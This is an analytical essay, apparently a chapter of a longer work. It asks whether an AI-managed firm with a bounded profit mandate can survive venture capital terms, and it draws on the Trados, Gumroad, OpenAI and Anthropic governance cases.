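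A firm could pay out idle cash and still keep a bounded mandate. But the Tokyo exchange told companies that buybacks and higher dividends alone were not enough, and that they should also invest in growth, through research, staff and equipment, wherever the return would exceed the cost of capital. Under that request, a company like Larkfield would have to explain to its shareholders why it had left a good site unused.

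## Why venture investors need open-ended growth

Larkfield can decline to invest in a second plant because it already owns one that pays for itself. A company that still has to buy its first plant needs money from others, and under premise 4, outside shareholders will supply it only if the company agrees to keep growing. Venture capital funds are the clearest test of this claim. They usually collect no dividends from the companies they back and profit by selling their shares.

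### The arithmetic of a fund

A venture fund is a partnership in which pension funds, university endowments and other outside investors commit money for about ten years. The fund's managers spend the first few years choosing companies and the rest helping them grow, selling the stakes and returning the proceeds. They typically charge about 2% of the committed money each year and keep 20% of the profit. They need good results from this fund to raise another.

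Suppose a fund raises $300m and aims to turn it into $900m. The managers keep 20% of the $600m profit, so the outside investors receive $780m, or 2.6 times what they put in. If their money was tied up for six years on average, they earned about 17% a year. They expect a high return like this for giving up access to their money. Sameer Gandhi, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, testified that nobody would give Sequoia money for ten or twelve years to earn 10% when they could invest in an index fund instead (Laster 2013, *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation*).

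Suppose also that the fund owns 15% of each company when it sells, after later investors have diluted its original stake. To collect $900m, it needs companies worth a total of $900m / 0.15 = $6bn. A firm that aims to be worth only $30m would contribute $4.5m, which is 1.5% of the fund.

The managers might hope to make up for modest companies by picking fewer failures. After $60m of fees over ten years they have $240m to invest, enough for 24 stakes of $10m. If a share p of the 24 companies succeeds, each reaching a value of V million dollars, and the others return nothing, the fund reaches its target when

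p × 24 × 0.15 × V = 900, or p = 250 / V

| Value of each successful company | Fund's 15% | Successes needed for $900m | Success rate needed among 24 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30m | $4.5m | 200 | Impossible |
| $250m | $37.5m | 24 | 100% |
| $1bn | $150m | 6 | 25% |
| $6bn | $900m | 1 | 4% |

Even with a 100% success rate, the fund would miss its target if its companies all stopped growing before they were worth $250m. If all 24 stopped at $30m, it would collect $108m and lose almost two thirds of its investors' money.

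Actual returns are very uneven. In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. An earlier version of the study, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2016), reports that about a quarter of investments lose money and almost a tenth return ten times the amount invested. A fund depends on that tenth, but its managers can't tell in advance which companies will be in it. They therefore want every company to have a chance of a return that large, and a profit cap removes that chance from the start.

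### Could a fund just pay less?

No sensible investor would pay $10m for 15% of a company that will never be worth more than $30m. At $1.5m, the same stake would triple to $4.5m if the company succeeded, but the fund would then need 200 successes to collect $900m, and its managers don't have time for that many. According to Gornall's (2019) summary of the survey, the average venture firm has five senior investors and makes four investments a year, so 200 would take fifty years. These investors spend about 18 hours a week on companies they have already backed. If they divided 200 companies equally, each investor would have 40 and could give each company about 27 minutes a week.

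A smaller fund could accept a lower ceiling on growth. A $9m fund with 24 companies would triple its money if a quarter of them reached $30m, but it would have less than $400,000 to invest in each. A firm with a limited goal may therefore find investors if it needs little money, but it would struggle to raise $10m from any one of them.

Dividends help a bounded firm somewhat more. Larkfield is worth $100m and pays out $10m a year. If it took five years to reach that profit, a fund with a 15% stake would collect $7.5m in dividends over the next five years and then sell the stake for $15m. Twenty-four Larkfields would bring in $540m, or 1.8 times the fund. That is a respectable return, but it assumes that none of the 24 firms fails, and no venture fund achieves that.

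The fund would also have to sell its stake eventually. Venture capitalists told Gompers and colleagues that they sell about three quarters of their successful companies to other firms and list the rest on a stock exchange. A firm that bought Larkfield could change its mandate immediately, while a listing would expose Larkfield to bidders and activists. So even if the fund tolerated a cap for ten years, the cap might be removed after the fund sold its stake.

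### The terms that come with the money

Venture investors in the United States nearly always buy preferred shares, which carry contractual rights that the common shares held by founders and employees lack. These contracts rarely mention a goal for the company, but several of the usual terms give investors influence over its goal.

A liquidation preference entitles the investors to a set amount, usually what they paid, before common shareholders receive anything from a sale. Preferred holders can normally give this up and convert to common shares if that pays more. For an investor who paid $10m for 15%, the result of a sale at value V is

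the larger of min(V, 10) and 0.15 × V

in millions of dollars. If Larkfield sold for $30m, this investor would collect $10m instead of $4.5m, so the preference softens the arithmetic above. It doesn't produce a profit, though. The investor receives the same $10m at any price from $10m to about $67m, and beyond that point gains 15 cents on every extra dollar.

Steady growth from $30m to $60m is therefore worth nothing to this investor, while a one-in-five chance of reaching $400m is worth $12m. A founder who owned the other 85% would value both. The investor does best by selling the company now or trying to make it very large, and a company whose goal is to stay at $30m offers neither option.

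Some preferred shares also earn a cumulative dividend. At 8% a year, an unpaid dividend on $10m adds $0.8m to the preference every year. A firm that stays the same size and doesn't pay this dividend leaves a little less for its founders each year. Larkfield could avoid this by paying the dividend in cash, which a company that spends everything on growth cannot do.

Board seats give investors a direct vote on the firm's mandate. A fund usually takes one seat when it invests, and after several funding rounds the investors may hold a majority of seats. They can then dismiss a chief executive or rewrite an AI manager's instructions without asking the founders.

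Investors with a minority of board seats rely on vetoes. In the translation-software company Trados, the first venture investors could block charter changes, new shares, dividends, share buybacks, changes to the number of directors, and a sale of control. The dividend veto would be especially awkward for Larkfield, whose mandate requires the AI manager to pay out all profit. An investor who preferred a second plant could refuse consent, and the cash would pile up until the board found a use for it. The investor could also use the buyback veto to stop Larkfield from spending the cash on buying out other shareholders who objected to the cap.

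A redemption right lets investors demand that the company buy back their shares after some years, often five. A bounded firm might welcome the chance to buy out its investors, but paying $10m at once could force it to borrow or sell. Delaware law also limits the company to redeeming shares with funds it can lawfully use for that purpose, which makes the right weaker than a debt. A drag-along clause lets certain shareholders who approve a sale require the others to go along with it. Founders who agree to one may lose the power to keep the company independent, even if they still run it.

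Gornall reports that venture capitalists are relatively inflexible about liquidation preferences and board control, but more willing to negotiate redemption rights and especially dividends. A founder who wants to keep a cap would therefore do best to ask for freedom to pay dividends.

### Trados

Jochen Hummel and Iko Knyphausen founded Trados in 1984. By 2000 it dominated the market for desktop translation software, and it raised venture money hoping to sell software to large companies and list its shares. Revenue grew from $13.9m in 2000 to $24.8m in 2003, rising 25% in the last year, but the company was still losing money. It had absorbed a rival, Uniscape, which made Sequoia a shareholder.

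Gandhi joined the Trados board for Sequoia. In 2003 he told his partners that the business was on track, but that Sequoia would at best get its capital back because it owned too little of the company. He decided to spend little time on it. At trial he said that growth of 5% or 10% was "flat in Silicon Valley".

In April 2004 the directors dismissed the chief executive and began looking for a buyer. They rejected a $40m offer from SDL, a competitor, and hired Joseph Campbell, who cut the losses. In the last quarter of 2004 the company had record revenue of $8.7m and a profit of $1.1m. In February 2005 Campbell showed the board a plan for growing independently, which he said they discussed for fifteen minutes. None of the venture firms would fund it, and the board told him to seek $60m from SDL.

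SDL paid that price in July 2005. By then the preferred shareholders' claims, including unpaid dividends, had reached $57.9m. Managers received the first $7.8m under a bonus plan that the board had adopted because managers would otherwise have gained little from a sale. The preferred shareholders took the remaining $52.2m. The common shareholders received nothing, and Marc Christen, who owned about 5% of the common stock, sued.

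The judge, Travis Laster, explained why venture funds sell companies like this. A partner's time is scarce, and a company that makes a modest profit takes as much of it as a promising one. Investors call such companies zombies or the "living dead". In one study he cites, a fifth of the sample fell into this group, and investors tried to sell or merge more than three quarters of them. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair*, Berger (2013), who had represented the directors, describes the facts of the dispute as common.

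Laster ruled that directors must try to maximize the company's value for its common shareholders. When the interests of common and preferred shareholders conflict, directors owe the preferred shareholders only what their contract promises. Six of the seven Trados directors had conflicts of interest. Campbell and Hummel stood to gain from the bonus plan, three were partners in venture firms, and the sixth had close ties to Sequoia. The directors therefore had to prove the sale was fair, and Laster found that they had not considered the common shareholders separately.

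The defendants won anyway. Their expert had valued Trados at $51.9m, assuming Campbell's plan went well, but the preferred shareholders were owed more than that. The preferred shareholders' claim grew by 8% a year, and Laster didn't believe Trados could grow fast enough to overtake it. The common shares were therefore worth nothing before the sale, so the common shareholders lost nothing from it.

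Trados never had a limited goal, which makes its case more worrying for a firm that does. Its managers wanted to grow the company and were succeeding, yet its investors still preferred to leave. The investors didn't push the company to maximize profit for its own sake, but took a certain $52.2m over a growth plan that had some chance of paying off. Premise 4 should therefore say that venture investors demand the prospect of very large growth and want a sale when that prospect fades. Either demand puts a limited goal at risk, and after a sale the buyer sets the firm's goal.

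The Trados directors spent $7.8m of the sale price on a bonus plan to persuade human managers to support a sale that left their ordinary shares worthless. An AI manager owns no shares and needs no bonus, so a board could switch it from running a laundry to preparing a sale by giving it new instructions.

### Are modest firms changed, or never chosen?

Gompers and colleagues cite an estimate that companies with venture money make up about half of all genuine new stock listings, although fewer than one company in 400 ever receives such money. This could be because investors make companies ambitious, or because they choose companies that already are.

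Venture investors give more credit for their returns to choosing companies than to helping them afterwards. In the survey, 49% of venture firms named the choice of companies as the most important source of their returns, and 27% named what they did for the companies after investing. An earlier study by Morten Sørensen, which used investment data, attributed about 60% to the choice of companies and 40% to the investors' later help.

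Puri and Zarutskie (2012), in *On the Life Cycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms*, followed American companies in census data over 25 years and paired venture-backed firms with similar firms that had no venture money. The backed firms were less likely to fail, mainly in the first years after the investment. They also grew much larger, whether they eventually succeeded or failed, but they were no more profitable when they were sold, listed or closed. This is what one would expect if investors paid for size first and profit later. But the census records cover a firm's industry, age and number of employees, so two firms can look identical in the data even if one founder wants a stock listing and the other a quiet income.

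The best evidence of pressure concerns who runs the company. *Venture Capital and the Professionalization of Start-Up Firms* (Hellmann and Puri, 2002) studied about 170 young companies in Silicon Valley and found that those with venture money were more likely to replace a founder with an outside chief executive, and did so sooner. Some founders stayed on in another post and others left altogether, so the change was not always friendly. Another study, cited by Gompers and colleagues, found that only about a third of venture-backed companies still had a founder as chief executive when they listed their shares. Many of these founders may have lacked the skills to run a large firm, as investors say. But investors with the power to replace a founder can also change the policies that founder set.

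Whether investors mainly screen out founders with modest goals or mainly press the firms they fund to grow makes little difference to premise 4. A firm with a limited goal either doesn't get the money or gets it and loses the limit. Screening does reduce the number of firms the premise covers, since more than 99% of companies never take venture money and their owners face no such pressure from a fund.

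### Gumroad

Gumroad, which lets writers, artists and others sell their work directly to customers, shows what can happen when a funded company stops growing quickly. Its founder, Sahil Lavingia, describes it in *Reflecting on My Failure to Build a Billion-Dollar Company*. He raised $1.1m in 2011 and $7m more in May 2012, when he was 19. At the time, he wanted a billion-dollar company as much as his investors did.

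Gumroad's founder, Sahil Lavingia, needed another $15m or more to grow the company further. Looking back, he thinks any month with less than 20% growth should have alarmed him. A company growing 20% a month becomes about nine times larger each year. Gumroad's growth stalled after November 2014, and new investors stayed away. In June 2015 the company took in $89,000 and lost $351,000. Some existing investors wanted him to close it and start something bigger with their money.

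Lavingia instead cut the staff from twenty to five and aimed for profit. A year later, monthly revenue had nearly doubled and Gumroad earned $10,000. Eventually Lavingia was the only one left. In November 2017 Kleiner Perkins, the fund that had led the $7m round, offered to sell its stake back for $1. The partner who handled the deal had left, nobody wanted to take over the board seat, and a loss helped with taxes. The sale cut the liquidation preferences from about $16.5m to $2.5m, so Lavingia and his staff could again hope to gain something from the company. By January 2024, Gumroad was taking in nearly $20m a year with no full-time employees, according to the podcast page *A Founder’s Failure to Build a Billion-Dollar Company* (2024).

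Sequoia sold Trados because its partners were short of time, and Kleiner Perkins let Gumroad go for the same reason. But Gumroad had no buyer offering $60m, and its founder, Lavingia, refused to close it. He never set a cap on profit, and he gained his freedom because Gumroad failed as a venture investment. A firm that planned on the same outcome would need investors who were willing to write off their money. Gumroad's case is also evidence that venture money does not always bind a company for good, since investors may give up claims that become unpromising enough.

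### Money that asks for less

Larkfield's founders had other ways to pay for a first plant, and each suits a bounded mandate differently.

| Source of money | What its provider receives | What it asks of the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loan | Interest and the sum lent | Enough profit to pay on time; usually assets to pledge |
| Revenue-based finance | A share of sales until a fixed total is paid | Sales that arrive soon; no claim after the last payment |
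| Retained earnings | Nothing goes to an outsider | Permission to keep some profit instead of paying it all out |
| Venture capital | A share of the company's value with no upper limit | A chance of very large growth, and an eventual sale or listing |

A bank's return is capped, so it may even like the order to stop expanding. It could lose its loan if a new plant failed, and it would earn no extra interest if the plant succeeded. Revenue-based finance is capped too. A provider might advance $1m and take 6% of monthly sales until it has received $1.4m. Fast growth gets it repaid sooner but doesn't increase the total.

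Venture debt is closer to venture capital than to the bank loan it resembles. In 2004 Trados borrowed from a specialist lender at 12% interest, with no financial conditions, and also gave the lender warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. Laster notes that such lenders see themselves as bridging a company to its next venture round or its sale, so they depend on other investors' expectations of growth.

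Banks usually want collateral or a record of profits, and a new firm may have neither. Larkfield could pledge its washing machines, but a software company has few assets a bank could seize. A new firm also has no profits to reinvest. Loans and retained earnings, the funding that best fits a bounded firm, are therefore hard to get at the start, when the firm needs them most.

Shareholders other than venture funds could fill the gap. Suppose the first plant cost $50m and a local investor wanted an average return of 10% a year from dividends. If the laundry were certain to earn $10m a year, she would pay the $50m for half of the shares. If it had a 50% chance of failing completely, she would need a 20% return if it succeeded, which is the whole $10m. At any higher risk of failure, even all of the capped profit would be too little for her. A maximizing firm could still attract her with the prospect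 of earning more than $10m.

Premise 4 is therefore too broad. A firm can sell shares and keep a limited goal if its business is fairly safe. The more likely a venture is to fail, the higher its ceiling has to be, and companies that develop new technology are often very likely to fail.

### Companies that need very little money

Founders who don't need investors' money can ignore their terms, and AI has made this easier. In a Financial Times article reprinted by The Irish Times, investors and founders describe starting companies with almost no capital or staff. Helena Gagern, who runs a venture fund in San Francisco, says she has seen companies earn tens of millions in their first year without venture money. She names none, and revenue isn't profit, but payment records are consistent with her account. According to Stripe figures in CzechCrunch's *Nová éra podnikání*, which relays Wall Street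 Journal reporting, the number of one-person firms with more than $1m in yearly revenue doubled in two years, and the number above $10m nearly tripled.

If this continues, premise 4 will apply to fewer AI-run firms. A founder who owns every share of a software business can tell its AI manager to earn $1m a year and no more, and nobody has a contractual right to object.

An AI-run firm may still need investors' money to pay for computing. Agents that work all day run up bills that can quickly reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to CzechCrunch. Ben Broca, who runs Polsia, a company that sells AI tools to operate small businesses, lost money on many of his customers' accounts for a long time. He eventually cut his costs by switching to free open-source models from China. But unlike the cost of a factory, most of a computing bill comes as the firm gains customers, so a firm that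 charges more than its agents cost can pay the bill from sales.

Competition is the more serious difficulty. Software that an agent can build in days is easy to copy, and a rival may have investors who will pay for it to sell below cost. Polsia shows how this could happen. It had one man in charge, ten thousand paying customers and sales heading for about $10m a year, and Broca still raised hundreds of millions of Czech crowns (100m crowns is a little under $5m). A self-funded competitor would have had to match prices that didn't cover Polsia's costs. A bounded firm has some protection, since it needs only enough customers to reach its target and can lose the rest. It has less protection if customers all want the largest supplier.

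Cheap software also does little to reduce costs for companies that need physical things. In the Financial Times article, a Helsinki company has an AI agent managing the construction of a biology laboratory, with about $500,000 to spend on instruments and contractors. Larkfield's AI manager can save on office staff, but it doesn't make the washing machines cheaper.

The companies that train the most capable AI models are the extreme case. They need billions of dollars for computing long before revenue covers the expense, and some of OpenAI's investors made their funding conditional on changes to its corporate structure.

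## How OpenAI and Anthropic tried to limit investors' claims

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic have needed more outside money than almost any other young company. Both raised it on unusual terms meant to stop investors from changing the company's purpose. OpenAI capped its investors' earnings, while Anthropic limits their power over decisions. Neither is an AI-run firm, since people still make the main decisions, and neither has set a profit or size at which it would stop growing.

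Both companies therefore asked investors to give up less than Larkfield would. An investor who accepts a distant cap on her return can still back a company that tries to become enormous. If a company's need for capital can lead it to drop even that cap, a bounded mandate is unlikely to last at a company with similar needs.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations. A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its stated purpose, and normally only the directors or a state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. Within a few years the founders concluded that donations would not pay for the computing they needed. In 2019 they set up a for-profit business under the charity's control, moved the staff into it and sold investors a share of its future profits.

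OpenAI's contracts capped the earliest investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the charity. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. It also advised investors to think of their money as close to a donation.

Suppose an investor paid $10m for 1% of everything the business would ever pay out, up to a cap of $1bn. If the business paid out $50bn in total, she would collect $500m, the same as an ordinary shareholder with a 1% stake. She would reach the cap once payouts totalled $100bn. If they totalled $500bn, she would still collect $1bn, and the charity would take the other $4bn of her 1%.

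A limit on investors' returns matters less the higher it is set. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, applies the 100-fold limit to Microsoft's $13bn investment, which gives $1.3tn. OpenAI would have had to become one of the largest companies in the world before that limit reduced Microsoft's return. Press reports in 2023 put Microsoft's actual limit at about $92bn, or seven times its investment.

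The cap on investors' returns did not give OpenAI a limited goal, just as giving its surplus to a charity would not give Larkfield one. An investor who had reached the cap would have stopped pushing for growth, but OpenAI's charity would have had more reason to push for it, because it would have received the profits above the cap.

### How the cap came off

In October 2024 investors put $6.6bn into OpenAI at a valuation of $157bn, with the right to ask for the money back if the company did not change its structure within two years. That December OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The charity that controlled the business would own a large stake but give up control. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40bn, and reserved the right to cut its investment to $20bn if OpenAI had not restructured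 by the end of the year.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have sued to block the plan, because a charity's assets must keep serving its purpose. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would keep control. The attorneys general then let the change go ahead, and OpenAI completed it on 28 October 2025.

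The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new PBC. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47%. All holders now own ordinary stock with no cap on returns. The Foundation appoints and can remove the PBC's directors. The agreement with the attorneys general requires those directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions.

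At OpenAI's valuation of $500bn, the Foundation's 26% was worth $130bn. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the caps on investors' and employees' returns had totalled $1tn, and the Foundation received nothing until the business had paid them in full.

| Total the business eventually pays out | Charity's part under the caps | Charity's part with a 26% stake |
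|---|---|---|
| $500bn | Nothing | $130bn |
| $1tn | Nothing | $260bn |
| $2tn | $1tn | $520bn |
| $5tn | $4tn | $1.3tn |

On these figures, the charity gains from the exchange if OpenAI pays out less than about $1.35tn and loses if it pays out more. OpenAI had adopted the cap for the case of extraordinary success, which is where the charity gave up the most. The charity also received a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which would offset part of the loss. New share issues will shrink its 26% stake.

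### Investors, simplicity or staff

The funding contracts are the best evidence that investors forced the change, because they set deadlines and financial consequences for missing them. But a 100-fold cap would hardly have mattered to anyone who bought in at $157bn, because it would not have applied until OpenAI was worth $15.7tn. If these investors objected to a cap at all, it must have been a much lower one. A cap of five times their money would have stopped their gains once OpenAI was worth $785bn, less than the $1tn at which it was considering a stock-market listing a year later, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

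OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave simplicity as a reason for dropping the caps on investors' returns. He wrote to staff in May 2025 that the capped structure had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not with many strong competitors, and that he wanted a normal structure in which everyone held stock. Different caps did complicate ownership, because two people with the same percentage stake could be entitled to different amounts, and shares must be identical to trade on a stock exchange. A company can still simplify its shares by giving them all the same cap, so simplicity explains why OpenAI abandoned its varied limits but not why it set no new one.

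The cap's effect on recruitment is harder to assess. OpenAI paid its researchers partly in units of future profit, while Google and Meta could offer publicly traded shares. This put OpenAI at a disadvantage, but mainly because the units were hard to sell. To make selling easier, OpenAI arranged for employees to sell units to investors. It also built ChatGPT and hired thousands of people while the cap was in force.

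Investors had also wanted the charity to lose control of OpenAI, or had at least accepted a plan in which it would. When the attorneys general resisted, OpenAI kept the charity in charge, and SoftBank still paid in full. Nobody with bargaining power insisted on keeping the cap on returns. The episode supports Premise 4, that a firm needing outside shareholders must accept a goal of growth, though it also suggests that investors cared more about an unlimited return than about votes.

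OpenAI's cap also had better protection than most firms could arrange for a limited mandate, but it lasted only six years. A charity worth billions stood to collect the surplus, and two attorneys general had the authority to defend the charity's interest. If Larkfield's board wanted to drop its own cap, no attorney general would have a reason to intervene.

### Musk's bid and lawsuit, and the delayed listing

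In February 2025, before OpenAI had settled its new structure, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4bn for control of the charity. Musk had helped fund OpenAI at the start and by then owned a competing AI company. Altman dismissed the offer at once, and the charity's board soon rejected it unanimously.

A charity has no shareholders, so Musk could not make a tender offer or propose new directors, and the bid ended when the board refused it. Control by a charity is therefore about the strongest defence a company can have against a takeover. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that the bid could still influence the price of the restructuring, because it gave the attorneys general a figure to compare with what the charity received for giving up its claims.

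Musk had also sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. In May 2026 a federal jury in California found that he had waited too long to bring his claims, and the judge accepted the verdict. Because the case was decided on timing, it did not establish whether a charity may commercialize its work in this way.

OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock-market listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed the listing. The agreement with the attorneys general may not be permanent. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change it if the company's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable price. The restrictions that survived the private funding rounds would then be tested again by a larger group of investors.

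### Anthropic's listing and its five classes of shares

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI to start the company, and they restricted votes rather than capping returns. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3bn from the offering and another $26bn from a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). At the end of the first day, its market value was $1.75tn.

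People who bought those shares can profit without limit from Anthropic's growth but have almost no say in how it is run. The company's prospectus describes five classes of shares, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out their rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | None |
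| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to protect its mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees, who have included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, have no financial interest in the company. The trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the directors it appoints could.

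Holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three directors together. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, hold two of the seats, and the filing did not name the third person, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. With 50.1% of that vote, the founders can decide all three seats. They decide by majority how to cast it, so four people can direct more votes than all the public shareholders combined.

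Someone who bought every Class A share on the market would hold 49.9% of the votes and could not elect any directors. The prospectus warns that the arrangement will make unwanted mergers, tender offers and attempts to remove directors harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Premise 3, in which an outsider buys control and replaces the mandate, is very weak here.

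The founders' power starts to expire when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Anthropic's board will then become staggered, like craigslist's, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the trust's share passed to someone with other aims, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

Anthropic raised money on these terms even though its prospectus warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission. Buyers paid for an unlimited share of the profits without getting control, much as OpenAI's investors had a year earlier. Both companies were at the front of a boom, so their fundraising doesn't show that ordinary firms would get the same terms. A company with modest prospects would have to offer more, and a company that promised to stop growing could not offer investors an unlimited share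 of the profits.

### Who can end the trust

The trust's security has been in doubt from the start. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), its legal advisers explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. They presented this power to make changes as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

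In June 2026, Fortune still described a rule that let a supermajority of investors end the trust. By the time of the listing, the terms had changed. NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires approval from all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, so any one founder can block it and outside investors can no longer do it on their own.

It is less clear how much the shareholder vote adds. If the founders' special share counts in that vote, the seven founders could carry it by themselves once they agreed. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that the founders and employees could instead join forces against the trustees and end the trustees' control in a dispute over whether to hold back a powerful model for more tests.

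They would have financial reasons to do so. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20bn, and the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth an estimated $232bn, according to NPR, or an average of about $44m each. Tallarita expects outside investors to put pressure on the company whenever a safety decision lowers the share price, even though they cannot outvote anybody.

Amodei answered such doubts on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". He also said the money had made the company stronger and so better able to do the right thing. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, though the pledge is voluntary. A founder with $20bn of shares would still have $4bn after giving that much away, and a founder who cares about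 the charities has a reason to want the shares to rise further.

The trust serves a purpose, so unlike an ordinary trust it has no beneficiaries who can sue a negligent trustee. Its advisers wrote that the company could sue, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that stockholders might take action against trustees who cost them money, but probably not against trustees who allow a dangerous and profitable product. The trust would fail if the trustees merely appointed agreeable directors, even if nobody dissolved it.

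### Pressure from staff and suppliers

The chapter takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who call it amoral drift when a listed company gradually gives up social commitments that many of its shareholders support. Suppose a bidder offers a premium for Larkfield's shares and plans to lift the cap. A woman with a hundred shares may like the cap, but her shares will not decide the outcome, so she does not feel responsible for it and takes the money. In Grossman and Hart's model, the same lack of influence instead led her to hold out for a better price. Directors who foresee that shareholders will sell lift the cap themselves to keep their jobs. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to do so.

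The remedies that follow from this theory, such as shares with extra votes or a board that shareholders cannot replace, weaken shareholders. The chapter argues that AI companies used them against the wrong group. OpenAI and Anthropic had too little cash, so they paid scarce researchers and computing suppliers partly in shares. This created what the chapter calls superstakeholders, people and companies that want profit as much as any shareholder does and can also cripple the firm by leaving. An employee on a fixed salary prefers a stable employer, but one who holds shares that could multiply in value gains from riskier choices.

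The chapter applies this to the events at OpenAI in November 2023. The charity's directors had no shareholders to satisfy and no duty to increase profit. They dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft promised jobs to all of them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. Employees had been about to sell units at a valuation of more than $80bn, nearly three times the previous year's, and investors had started to withdraw from the sale. Altman had said a few months before that OpenAI's work would practically stop without the computing Microsoft provided.

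This is good evidence that staff and a supplier can defeat a board over which shareholders have no power. It is weaker evidence about their motives. The chapter describes its own account of those motives as speculation, and Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that people still dispute what happened. The board had explained very little, many employees admired Altman, and staff who held no units might also have preferred a job at Microsoft to a company in chaos.

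The end of the profit cap fits the argument only in part. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and Microsoft used that position to secure a 27% stake and a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250bn of its computing services. Employees also gained from the cap's removal. But the deadlines came from SoftBank and the other new investors, who supplied neither labour nor computers. The chapter describes the threat from traditional shareholders at such companies as almost nonexistent. That is true of their voting power, but a company that expects to need another $40bn has to listen to whoever might provide it.

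The theory has not yet had a clear test at Anthropic, because the trust and the founders have not fought in public. The share classes partly address the problem. Strategic partners hold stock with no general vote, and employees' special shares carry votes only on limited matters. But suppliers can still withhold computing, and engineers can still resign. NDTV Profit puts Anthropic's cloud liabilities at $750bn, and creditors can make a company pursue revenue without having a seat on its board.

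Employees with valuable shares do not always want speed. Anthropic exists because seven people left OpenAI over how to develop AI safely. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, complaining that products had come before safety, and joined Anthropic. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei then published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. But these were resignations by a few people, and the only time nearly all of either company's staff threatened to leave together, they wanted a commercially successful chief executive back.

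The chapter discusses paying staff more shares if the company meets safety goals, but argues that probably nobody can measure such goals fairly and that a three-year reward probably can't cover a danger decades away. Its more useful suggestion for a bounded firm is cheap debt that converts into shares if the company abandons its mission. Suppose Larkfield, worth $100m, has $20m of such debt, so its shareholders' part is worth $80m. If somebody lifts the cap, the firm is worth $150m, but the debt converts into 47% of the shares. The old shareholders keep 53% of $150m, which is about $80m again, so an activist could not offer them a gain from lifting the cap.

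But the lenders would then hold shares worth about $70m instead of $20m of debt, so they have a strong reason to want the promise broken. A buyer could also buy both the debt and the shares and keep the whole gain. The device works only if the lenders care about the cap, and according to the chapter there are probably too few such lenders to finance an AI company. Larkfield needs far less money and might find them among the hotels and the town that depend on it.

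### A protected board can still maximize

If Larkfield had a founder's share with 50.1% of the votes and a trust that appointed most of its directors, no buyer could force it to build the second plant. This structure would protect a mandate to earn as much as possible equally well, because it determines only who may set the goal.

Anthropic's leaders have used their freedom to forgo some income. The company considers image and video generators commercially attractive but does not offer them, because it prefers to use its computers for research and safety. It has also restricted access to a model that was unusually good at hacking. These are side constraints, and a company can observe all of them and still have a mandate to maximize.

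Amodei has described a similar limit on Anthropic's pace. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports a CNBC interview in which he compared recent progress in AI to a driver who used to travel at 60 miles an hour and could now travel at 200. He said Anthropic would hold itself to 90 and spend the rest of its new capacity on doing the work properly. That is still 50% faster than before, and it limits the company's speed without setting a point at which it would stop. The same article cites an evaluation by the nonprofit METR, which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

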